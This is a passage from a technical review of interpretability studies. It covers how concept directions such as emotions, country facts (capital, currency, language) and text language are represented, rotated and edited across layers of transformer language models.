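Sofroniew and colleagues reported that the geometry of their 171 emotion vectors was stable through much of Claude Sonnet 4.5, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. At each of 14 layers, they computed the cosine between every pair of emotions, then compared these sets of cosines across layers. They did not compare the vector for "calm" at one layer with the vector for "calm" at another, so their result does not contradict a 73-degree turn.

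Four dimensions are enough to show the difference:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer | Cosine between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Concept B | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Coupling of A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

Both directions have turned 90 degrees, but their coupling is unchanged. Henry's measure would show complete rotation, while the comparison used for Claude would show perfect stability.

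*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared the 15 pairwise cosines between six emotion directions across layers in three models. For written stories, the sets of cosines at any two sampled layers had a similarity of at least 0.89. For photographs, the similarity was lower between some groups of layers.

Hollowell's results from Gemma 2 27B suggest that both things can happen in one model. Hollowell repeated the emotion experiment at all 46 layers and compared the cosines at each layer with those at layer 31. The similarity averaged 0.887 over the first twelve layers and 0.999 over layers 27 to 34.

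Hollowell also multiplied each emotion vector by the matrix that produces the model's word scores, and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23. The matrix is the same for every layer, and the ranks depend on a vector's direction rather than its length, so the emotion vectors must have turned between these layers. The cosines between the emotion vectors changed much less. In the ten layers up to layer 21, these cosines already had a similarity of 0.898 with the cosines at layer 31.

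Much of this stable pattern may come from the words in the stories. When Hollowell averaged the token embeddings without running any layers, the similarity to layer 31 was already 0.882. Stories about fear and stories about panic share vocabulary, so their averages start close together and stay close unless the layers separate them. A few relations changed. The axis from low-energy to high-energy emotions was barely present in the embeddings and became clear only in the later layers.

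Henry cites the Claude result in *The Concept Allocation Zone* to support the idea that models form stable concept representations. The result is evidence that the relations between concepts are stable, but it does not show how far each concept's direction turns from layer to layer.

### Does a layer turn every direction together?

If a layer rotated the whole space, every concept direction would turn, but the couplings between them would stay the same. Conversely, if all the couplings among any set of directions are identical at two layers, a single rotation carries each direction at one layer to its counterpart at the other. Comparing couplings across layers therefore directly tests whether the concepts could have turned together.

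By this test, the emotion vectors in layers 27 to 34 of Gemma 2 27B, except layer 31, come close to sharing a single rotation, while those in the early layers do not. The published similarities are a slightly weaker test than the table itself because they compare the pattern of the cosines, not their size. If every cosine between different emotion vectors fell by half, the similarity would stay high, but no rotation could produce that change.

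Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, studied what layers do to small changes in an activation. They ran a prompt through a GPT-2 model, held the activations of all the other tokens fixed, and changed the last token's activation slightly before a layer. For small enough changes, the effect on the layer's output is close to linear:

change after the layer ≈ A × change before the layer

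The matrix A depends on both the layer and the prompt. They reduced each matrix to 32 dimensions and multiplied the matrices for successive layers together. The product predicts how much adding a concept's direction at a given layer will change the concept's score at the end of the model. They tested these predictions by making the same additions in the full model on ten tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. The average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.77 in GPT-2 small, 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large.

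A linear description works very well in the largest of the three models and less well in GPT-2 small. But a linear map can turn different directions by different amounts. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 1) by 45 degrees, to (1, 1), so the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.71. The matrix A also differs from prompt to prompt, so these results don't give a single map for each layer that applies to every text.

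Nettasinghe and Joseph estimated each concept's direction afresh at every layer, so their results don't show that a layer carries the direction to the one found at the next layer. An experimenter could test this with their data by multiplying the currency direction at one layer by the average matrix A and comparing the result with the currency direction at the next. A difference could come from attention, which brings in information about currency from earlier words. The matrix A omits this information because it is calculated with those words held fixed.

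Context seems to move different words differently. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: w.") and in sentences that drew attention to a specific aspect of the word, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral sentence from the activation in the specific one, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters.

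The strongest axis of variation in the resulting displacements accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance, so no single axis dominated. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

The displacements still had much in common. Their typical angle from the average displacement was about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in such large spaces would be close to 90 degrees apart. Changing the context therefore seems to give every word a shared shift plus one specific to that word. If this holds for country names, averaging over many countries would keep the shift that a sentence about money gives all of them and cancel much of what is specific to Japan or Peru.

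Hu and colleagues compared contexts at a fixed depth, so their result is only indirect evidence of what happens between layers. The proposed GPT-2 small experiment on language, currency and nationality would give more direct evidence. If the coupling between language and nationality falls with depth, as predicted for last-word activations, the layers must be turning the two directions differently.

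## Country facts: which are read together and which can be changed alone

A direction for currency as a topic shows that a sentence is about money, but not how a model gets from Japan to "yen" or whether an experimenter could change Japan's currency inside the model without changing Japan's language. Researchers have studied both questions using facts about countries and cities, mostly in models of 2 to 20 billion parameters, larger than those considered so far.

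### A matrix that reads one fact

A relation decoder starts from s, the activation at the last token of a subject such as "Japan" in a middle layer. From it, the decoder estimates o, the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the first token of the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

W is a matrix, and b is a vector that stays the same for every subject. Unlike a single added vector, the matrix can map two countries to the same language. In an invented example with two numbers per country, Brazil is (2, 1) and Portugal is (2, 5). A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to 0 maps both to (2, 0). Adding b = (0, 3) then gives (2, 3), which could be the point for "Portuguese". A currency decoder would have to keep the second number, because Brazil uses the real and Portugal uses the euro.

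*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* derives W from the model itself, without training anything. Write F for everything the model does between s and o. Close to a known subject s₀, F behaves almost like a straight line:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀), so b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of o changes per small change in each entry of s. The procedure computes W and b for eight subjects, each time with the other seven as solved examples in the prompt, and averages the results.

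Applying the same approximation to a function of one number shows how it can underestimate large changes. The slope of F(s) = s² at s₀ = 3 is 6, which gives the line 6s − 9. At s = 3.1, the line gives 9.60, close to the true value of 9.61. At s = 5, it gives 21 instead of 25 because F gets steeper as s increases. Similarly, W underestimated how much GPT-J's output changed between two countries. For capitals, the actual change was about 4.2 times the predicted change. Multiplying W by 2.25 for every relation raised the average score across relations from 0.43 to 0.59.

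Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the decoder and the full model rank the same token first. For capitals in GPT-J, it was between 0.84 and 0.87, depending on the wording of the prompt.

A second test runs the decoder backwards. To move the answer from Tokyo to Lima, the experimenter solves for the change in s that should produce the change in o:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the inverse leaves out the weakest directions of W, which would add mostly noise. The experimenter adds Δs to the activation for Japan and lets the model continue. With these edits, the model gave the intended capital 92 to 94% of the time. For almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the decoder matched the model's answers, so a relation can be easier to change than to read.

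Whether a decoder works also depends on the layer. For the relation between athletes and their sports, decoders worked at about layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then failed abruptly. The drop disappeared when the prompt put the sport directly after the name. One explanation is that the late layers at the name's position are used to predict the next word, which in the ordinary prompt is "plays" rather than the sport.

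The only small transformer in these experiments was GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters. Relations that had faithful decoders in GPT-J tended to have them in GPT-2 XL too (a rank correlation of 0.85). Given eight solved examples, GPT-2 XL also named the right currency for about 20 of the remaining 22 countries and the right language for about 15 of 16.

### Currency is again the exception

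Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They also measured how prominent each answer is in the subject's vector when the prompt does not ask for that fact. They estimated a Jacobian in the same way on the neutral prompt "Japan is known for" and applied it to the difference between Japan's vector and those of other countries. They used the result to rank the whole vocabulary and recorded the rank of the model's usual answer.

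| Relation | Faithfulness of the decoder | Median rank of the answer in the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 1.00 | about 17 |
| Personal name to birthplace | 0.97 | about 21 |
| Person to native language | 0.92 | about 49 |
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | about 6 |
| City to country | 0.89 | about 3 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | about 7 |
| Country to currency | 0.40 | about 31,000 |

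The scores for language, capital and largest city are each based on fewer than ten test countries. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and the multiplier using the same subjects they scored. Neither problem is likely to explain so wide a gap between currency and the other facts. Static word vectors were also weak on currency.

Across 28 relations, the answer's prominence had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether a relation is linear depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains, and less on the relation itself.

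When the model wrote freely about each country, it mentioned the currency for 20% of countries and the largest city for 21%. Yet the largest city ranks near the top in the neutral prompt and has a faithful decoder. Something other than how readily the model mentions each fact must explain why currency differs, and it is not yet clear what.

The choice of comparison subjects can also hide an answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on 61 French speakers. The token "French" had a median rank of 47 when they subtracted the vectors of eight people who did not speak French, but 665 when they subtracted those of eight other French speakers, because the shared part cancelled. However, shared answers probably don't explain the result for currency, because each currency in the data belongs to 1.3 countries on average, compared with 1.7 for each language.

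### One part for the country, one for the kind of fact

A decoder has two parts, a term that depends on the country, Ws, and a constant, b. To see what each contributes, Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Brazil, Nigeria and Turkey, and for which the model gave both cities correctly. They then kept b from one relation and replaced Ws with the same term from elsewhere.

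| Source of the country term | Correct capitals, of 22 | Correct largest cities, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | 12 | 12 |
| The other of these two relations | 12 | 8 |
| Neutral prompt ("is known for") | 7 | 4 |
| Currency prompt | 6 | 5 |
| None (b alone) | 0 | 0 |

With the constant b for capitals, the decoder produced as many capitals when the country term Ws came from the largest-city relation as when it came from the capital relation. So b largely determines the kind of answer, and Ws determines which country it belongs to.

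The currency row is the most useful one for judging whether country facts are coupled. The currency decoder's matrix, estimated from questions about money, gave half as many correct capitals as the capital decoder's own matrix. It did much worse on currencies, giving the correct one for one of ten countries at the same multiplier. It seems to identify the country at least some of the time but then fail to turn it into a currency.

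This division may not hold for every relation. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, dropped b and still matched the model's answers 90% of the time on relations between word forms. A word and its plural share most of their meaning, so decoding one from the other requires a smaller change.

### How often a fact must appear in training

The capital decoder was right for seven of nine well-known countries but only five of thirteen mentioned less often in texts. Some of its wrong answers were famous cities connected to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. One would expect such errors if the linear structure forms only after enough exposure in training.

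Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They took 25 factual relations and counted how often each subject and its object, such as "Japan" and "yen", appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, they did this at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, and estimated new decoders at each point. They used the backward test, which measures the share of edits that produce the intended answer.

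The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of its edits. Above a certain count, success was consistently higher than 90%, whether the model reached that count early or late in training:

| Model | Parameters | Average joint appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

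If this pattern is general, smaller models need more exposure to a fact before they store the relation linearly, but three models are too few to show that it is. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't give the number of mentions needed for one country's currency. They are not strict requirements either, since some relations below the threshold also had good decoders.

A model can know a relation without representing it very linearly when the related terms rarely appear together in its training data. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits through the decoder worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average.

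The evidence is correlational because nobody retrained a model with more or fewer mentions of a relation. Rohweder and colleagues found weaker links in OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with how often the subject and answer appeared together and 0.57 with the frequency of the answer alone. They scored reading instead of editing and counted whole documents, which could explain some of the difference. The frequency of the subject was only weakly correlated with faithfulness (0.14). Country names are common everywhere, so the rarity of words like "kwanza" is a more promising explanation for the currency results than a shortage of text about Angola.

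### Trying each decoder on every other relation

If a model uses the same mechanism for two facts about a country, a decoder for one might work for the other. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the decoder for each relation to the subjects of every other relation and counted how often it gave the other relation's correct answer. They compared the decoder's output with the true answer, whereas the earlier studies compared it with the model's own answer.

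They began with the 47 relations from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Most decoders did best on their own subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation. They then assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. One group of eight had countries as its only answers, including cities, landmarks, foods and ethnic groups. Four of the eight bear on language and nationality, and two relations from outside the group complete the comparison:

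| Relation | Starts from | Leads to | In the country group |
|---|---|---|---|
| City in country | a city | a country | yes |
| Landmark in country | a landmark | a country | yes |
| Name birthplace | a personal name | a country | yes |
| Primary language spoken in a country | a language | a country | yes |
| Country language | a country | a language | no |
| Country currency | a country | a currency | no |

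Decoders in the country group worked well on one another's subjects, while scores between groups with no common property were zero. This pattern appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder extracts a property, such as "the country this belongs to", from whatever subject it receives, rather than encoding the relation between a landmark and its location.

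The list has no relation from a country to its nationality adjective. The closest is birthplace, whose decoder shares the country property with the decoder for cities. Language belongs to the same group only when the relation goes from language to country. From country to language, the answer is a word like "Portuguese" or "Japanese", which a decoder that outputs countries cannot produce.

The prominence results support this reading. In OLMo-3-7B, a city's country ranked about third in the neutral prompt, so a decoder mostly brings out what the city's vector already makes prominent.

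Some of the other overlaps are weaker evidence. Decoders for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics scored around 0.65 on one another, but there are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Other decoders overlapped because they did something trivial. The decoder for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because "cold" and "coldest" begin with the same token. The relations about age did not overlap, although the experimenters had expected them to.

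Christ and colleagues also compressed all 47 matrices together. In GPT-J these contain about 788 million numbers, and a shared structure with fewer than a million numbers did better than the separate decoders. That comparison favours the compressed version, because it learned from the correct answers while each separate decoder was built from eight examples. On pairs from the larger list that were held out of training, the compressed decoders averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

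Testing one relation's decoder on another relation can miss what the two have in common, as the swaps of country terms show. The full capital decoder gives "Brasília" for Brazil, so it scores zero on the largest-city question, yet the two relations' country terms were almost interchangeable. A high score between two decoders shows that they extract the same property, but a low score can mean either that they use different information about the country or that they use the same information and convert it into different kinds of answer. The zero scores between groups therefore can't show that a model stores a country's language separately from its currency.

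### Changing a city's country without changing its language

Interventions test more directly whether one fact can be changed without changing the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark for such interventions, and ran it on Llama 2 7B. The benchmark includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain part of the activation for "Paris" holds its continent. The test takes that part from the activation for "Tokyo" and puts it into the model while it processes "Paris":

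h(new) = h(Paris) + P(h(Tokyo) − h(Paris))

The matrix P keeps only the part being swapped. For a single direction u, the swap replaces Paris's projection onto u with Tokyo's. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The benchmark's final score is the average of two scores, Cause and Iso. Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes Tokyo's value, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes keep Paris's values.

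| Method for finding the part | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe, trained adversarially | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Search for a subspace that changes the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Same search, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

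An intervention that changes nothing scores 50 on this benchmark. Its Iso is 100, because the benchmark uses only facts that the model knows, and its Cause is 0 whenever the two cities differ. Compared with that baseline, the sparse autoencoder and the probe achieved no useful separation, and the best method achieved only a modest one. The probe's result illustrates a problem that applies to concept directions generally, which is that a direction that can be used to read a city's country does not necessarily change the country alone.

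The best method also had an advantage because it was trained to do exactly what the benchmark measures, but testing on unseen entities and prompts rules out simple memorisation. The figures are averages over five kinds of subject, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, so they are indirect evidence about countries and languages.

A perfect score may not be the right goal for cities. If an intervention moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe, the model's facts about Paris contradict each other. A model might also compute a city's language from its country in a later layer, in which case changing the country would change the language too, even if the intervention had targeted exactly the right part of the activation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be impossible to separate, and they treat a failure to separate them as information about how the model organises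 its knowledge.

### Swapping countries and questions in Gemma 2 2B

Interventions work far better when they separate the country from the kind of fact. Deng and colleagues changed the model's answers using their sparse-autoencoder features for countries and kinds of fact.

To find the features, they took the five most active at each token in every layer and linked those in neighbouring layers whose activity had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each remaining connected group was a candidate for a country or a kind of fact.

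Asked for China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Switching off the group for China changed the leading answers to Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The model still named capitals, but not China's, which fits the division between b and Ws in OLMo-3-7B.

To replace one country with another, Deng and colleagues switched off the first country's group and amplified the second's. When they amplified Nigeria's group in a prompt asking for China's language, the model answered "English" with a probability of 71%, and "Yoruba" was the next most likely answer. They used the same method to swap one kind of fact for another (capital, currency or language), and then swapped the country and the kind of fact together. They counted an intervention as successful if the model gave the answer for the new combination.

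| What they swapped | Capital | Currency | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Kind of fact (by the new kind) | 100% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Both (by the new kind) | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% |

Currency was again the hardest, though by a much smaller margin than for linear decoders. Some successes were also narrow. Changing a question about China's language into one about its currency made "Yuan" the top answer with a probability of only 12%, while "Chinese" still had about 6%.

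Using only the most influential feature from each group lowered the averages to 83%, 83% and 75%, so one sparse-autoencoder feature does not capture everything the model uses to represent a country. Switching off country-fact groups had only small side effects on other tasks. Word-translation accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, and accuracy on verb forms did not change.

The experiment covered ten countries, and people chose the groups of features partly by checking that switching them off had sensible effects. This selection raises the success rates, although the final tests used prompts worded differently from those used to find the features. Deng and colleagues ruled out smaller models such as GPT-2, which mistook Lagos for Nigeria's capital and did not keep its answers short. GPT-2 XL did well on currency when given eight solved examples, so an experiment on a small model would probably need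 them too.

These success rates are consistent with the low scores on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a country can be changed alone, such as giving China the naira while leaving its language as Chinese. Swapping China for Nigeria changes the capital, currency and language together, and swapping "language" for "currency" changes the question, so neither swap makes that kind of change.

### Why three measures of coupling can disagree

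The studies of country facts measure coupling by testing one fact's decoder on another fact's subjects or by checking an intervention for side effects. The cosine between two directions is a third measure. An invented model shows how these measures can disagree. It gives each country two numbers, where the first is 1 if French is an official language and the second is 1 if the country uses the euro.

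| Country | French | Euro |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 |
| Senegal | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 |
| Peru | 0 | 0 |

The model outputs "French" if the first number is above 0.5 and "euro" if the second is, so it reads the two facts from separate numbers.

The difference of means still couples language and currency. The three French-speaking countries average (1, 2/3) and the others (0, 1/3), which gives a French direction of (1, 1/3). The same calculation for the euro gives (1/3, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, entirely because of the choice of countries: two of the three French-speaking ones use the euro, compared with a third of the others.

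The language decoder scores 0 on currency questions because it never outputs "euro". That happens to match how this model works, but the score would also be 0 if both decoders read the same number.

Whether adding the French direction also changes the currency depends on how strongly it is added. Adding it once to Japan gives (1, 0.33), and the model's output changes for the language but not for the currency. Adding it twice gives (2, 0.67), and the model also gives the euro as Japan's currency. Adding (1, 0) instead would never change the currency, however large the step.

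A low cosine also doesn't guarantee that one fact can be changed alone. Even if the two directions are at right angles, a later layer might recalculate the euro number from the French one. Changing a country's language would then change its currency, and a cosine measured before that layer would not show this.

Another way to get directions is to run a decoder backwards. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) start from an answer and find the direction in the subject's activation that leads to it. For instance, a decoder from cities to countries gives one direction for cities in France and another for cities in Germany. In the invented model, this method would give (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for the euro, so the cosine between them would be 0 instead of 0.6.

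An experimenter can get the same result from differences of means by balancing the countries. Among France, Senegal, Germany and Japan, half of the French-speaking countries and half of the others use the euro, so the two differences of means are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

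## The language of the text: how it separates from meaning by layer

The language of a text is easier to isolate than currency or nationality, because translation changes the language and keeps most of the content. Researchers have also studied how language relates to meaning at each layer more closely than they have for the other two concepts, and some of this work used small models.

### Eighty-eight languages in one model

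*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) studied XLM-R, a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. XLM-R learned from text in 100 languages by filling in hidden words, so, unlike GPT-2, it uses the words on both sides of a token.

For each of 88 languages, Chang and colleagues computed the average activation over 262,000 tokens of web text and the directions in which the activations varied most. The median language needed 335 of the 768 directions to account for most of its variation. They then projected activations from one language into the space of another and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words.

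It became much worse, but only moderately worse in the middle layers if they first moved the second language's space so that its centre lay on the first language's average. The languages therefore vary in similar directions around different centres, and a difference of means captures much of what separates them. In layers 6 to 11, the remaining mismatch was equivalent to rotating a space by less than five degrees or stretching it by a factor of less than 1.6. The same distance sounds less negligible as a stretch than as a rotation.

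The model also uses these differences. Adding the difference between two languages' averages to the activations at one layer made XLM-R predict more words from the second language. Chang and colleagues got a stronger effect by also removing whatever lay outside the second language's space. Averaged over layers, the share of predicted tokens from the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%. (The 10% comes from tokens that the two languages have in common.)

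Chang and colleagues also found the axes that best separate the languages at layer 8. When they projected activations from layers 5 to 9 onto these axes, the plots looked almost the same, though they did not compare cosines. This result is compatible with the large rotations Henry measured for other concepts, because a difference of means can rotate while its projection onto a fixed axis stays the same.

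### How much of a word's position is language

Averages over web text mix a language with its usual topics. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) avoids this by using the same 101 basic concepts, such as water, dog and night, in 135 languages. The measurements come from the 12-layer encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model with 600 million parameters. The encoder processes the text to be translated.

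Mathewson splits each activation into four parts:

activation = overall average + concept part + language part + remainder

The concept part for "water" is the average of "water" over all languages minus the overall average. The language part for Thai is the average of all Thai words minus the overall average. An invented example with two numbers per word shows how the split works:

| | French | Thai |
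|---|---|---|
| Water | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Dog | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

The overall average is (0, 0). The concept parts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the language parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and there is no remainder. Each word's vector has a squared length of 5, of which 4 comes from the concept and 1 from the language, so concepts account for 80% of the variance and languages for 20%. There would be a remainder if, for example, the Thai word for "dog" had a second meaning that moved its vector away from (−2, −1).

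At the encoder's last layer, the real shares depended heavily on context:

| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word inside "I saw a … near the river." | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The sentence was always in English, whatever the word's language. Attention brings the same English context to every word, which removes most of the difference between languages. The encoder also receives a tag naming the word's language, so part of the language share may come from the tag instead of the word.

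Mathewson computed these shares only for the last layer. For the other layers, there are two average distances, defined as 1 minus the cosine, for words in the English sentence in 39 languages:

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Between translations of one concept | Between different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.462 |
| 11 | 0.198 | 0.680 |

From layer 6 to layer 10, translations moved closer together while different concepts stayed equally far apart. This suggests that the shared English context was not simply making all the words more alike, since that should have brought different concepts closer too. In the last layer, translations spread out again, mainly for pronouns and verbs, but not for concrete nouns such as "rain" and "dog".

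A model that predicts the next word shows a similar pattern. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained linear probes on BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual transformer, to identify the language of a text from one randomly chosen token. In the trained model, accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. The last layers need information about the language because the next word has to be in the right one.

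After only 1,000 training steps, probes could identify a text's language well at every layer, but further training made it harder to identify in the early and middle layers. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to compression. A model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once instead of once per language. They also found neurons that respond to a concept in Spanish sentences. When they manipulated these neurons during generation, the model wrote coherent English text related to the concept, so the neurons did not encode Spanish along with the concept.

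### First the output language, then the word

Probes show where language is readable, but not the order in which a model selects a language and a word. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) investigated this order in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, using Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. Each prompt gives five translated words as examples, then a new word, and ends with the opening quotation mark of its translation.

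Take one prompt that asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another that asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The intervention has three steps:

1. Run the book prompt and save the activation of its last token after a chosen layer.
2. Run the lemon prompt and, after the same layer, replace the last token's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the predicted word.

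The outcome depends on the layer:

| Layer of the replacement | Predicted word |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the saved activation contains nothing specific to the translation, so the later layers get both the output language and the concept from the lemon prompt. Between layers 12 and 16, it contains Italian as the output language but not yet the concept, which still comes from the lemon prompt, so replacing the activation there changes only the language. After layer 16, it contains both.

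Changing only the concept requires replacing activations at a different token. Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the French word for "lemon" with those from the end of the German word for "book", from a chosen layer through the last. The model then predicted the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, information about the concept has already begun to reach the prompt's last token.

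These results are still compatible with a model that stores "book in German" as one indivisible item and has a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different input languages. If each activation is a concept part plus a language part, the average is

book + (German + Dutch + Chinese + Spanish + Russian) / 5

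Averaging a concept's representations across languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The result held in five other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This fits a model that represents concept and language separately, since averaging would then preserve the concept and blur only the language. If the two were inseparable, averaging should have impaired the model's predictions.

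This supports the kind of sum Mathewson measured in NLLB-200, though only for translating single words. The concept parts may also differ slightly between languages, since an average of similar vectors would still work. The order of the two steps is less general than their separation. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, replacements produced the "lemon in Italian" answer less strongly, which suggests that the steps overlap more. These results also concern the language the model is about to write, whereas Chang and colleagues and Mathewson measured the language of the text it reads.

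### What a second language does to English

If several languages share concept parts, learning another language could change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters and 12 layers, all with the same design and tokenizer. The bilingual models learned English and one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

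The activations of two separately trained models have no common axes, so at each layer the experiment finds the rotation that best aligns 3,000 common English words in the two models. It then projects 1,000 other English concepts onto 50 directions, each running from one word to its counterpart, such as from "white" to "red". "Wedding dress" might lie nearer to "white" in one model than in the other. The experiment measures the average size of these differences.

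Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random numbers, so the reported shift is the disagreement beyond this baseline. The table adds the baseline and the ratio of the two:

| What the two models have in common | Median shift | Baseline | Shift as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
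| Total training, same documents | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

In the last two rows, the bilingual model was trained on half as much English as the other model, which may explain part of the larger shift. The first two rows don't have this problem, but there the bilingual model was trained for twice as long.

The shift was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions), but it was small. Most of the disagreement between a bilingual and an English-only model would have appeared without the second language. The baseline comes from only three pairs of models, and it varied between pairs by about as much as the shifts in the first two rows (a standard deviation of 0.18). Each bilingual condition had only one training run. The comparisons also reuse English-only models, so one unusual model could raise many of the shifts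 at once.

The shift, averaged over the eight languages, was small at the embedding, largest in the middle layers and smaller again near the end. The experiment fits a new rotation at every layer, so the peak doesn't come from measuring later layers along axes fitted to earlier ones. The peak also remained after scaling every vector to length 1, so longer activations don't explain it.

Length matters more for the paper's finding that the shift is much larger in activations than in token embeddings (0.386 against 0.014). The average baselines differ almost as much (2.73 against 0.13), so the shift is about 14% of the baseline in activations and 11% in token embeddings.

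*Double Trouble* does not establish why the middle layers shift most. One explanation consistent with the results from XLM-R, NLLB-200 and BLOOM is that the first layers depend on which English word the model has just read, and the last on which English word it must predict, so another language has little effect on them. In the middle layers, a vector also used for Chinese or French would have to work for both languages. Cultural associations are not needed to explain the shift, because 100 ordinary physical words, including body parts, shifted at least as much as the other concepts (0.483 against 0.386).

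### Which language directions overlap

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the direction from English to French is independent of the one from German to Spanish within a single multilingual model. It compares all 28 pairings of eight languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

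The study's directions are averages over translated word pairs, computed from the output vectors that the model uses to score each possible next word. They therefore give one coupling for the whole model, not one per layer. The study measured angles with the causal inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that corrects for how the output vectors vary.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly at right angles. Pairs that share a language, such as English to French and English to German, overlapped, as expected, because both directions use English as the baseline.

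The more interesting exceptions involve related languages. In Qwen3-4B, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French from Spanish text. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Give each language a vector of length 1, named by its initial. The product of "French minus Spanish" and "Italian minus Portuguese" is

F·I − F·P − S·I + S·P

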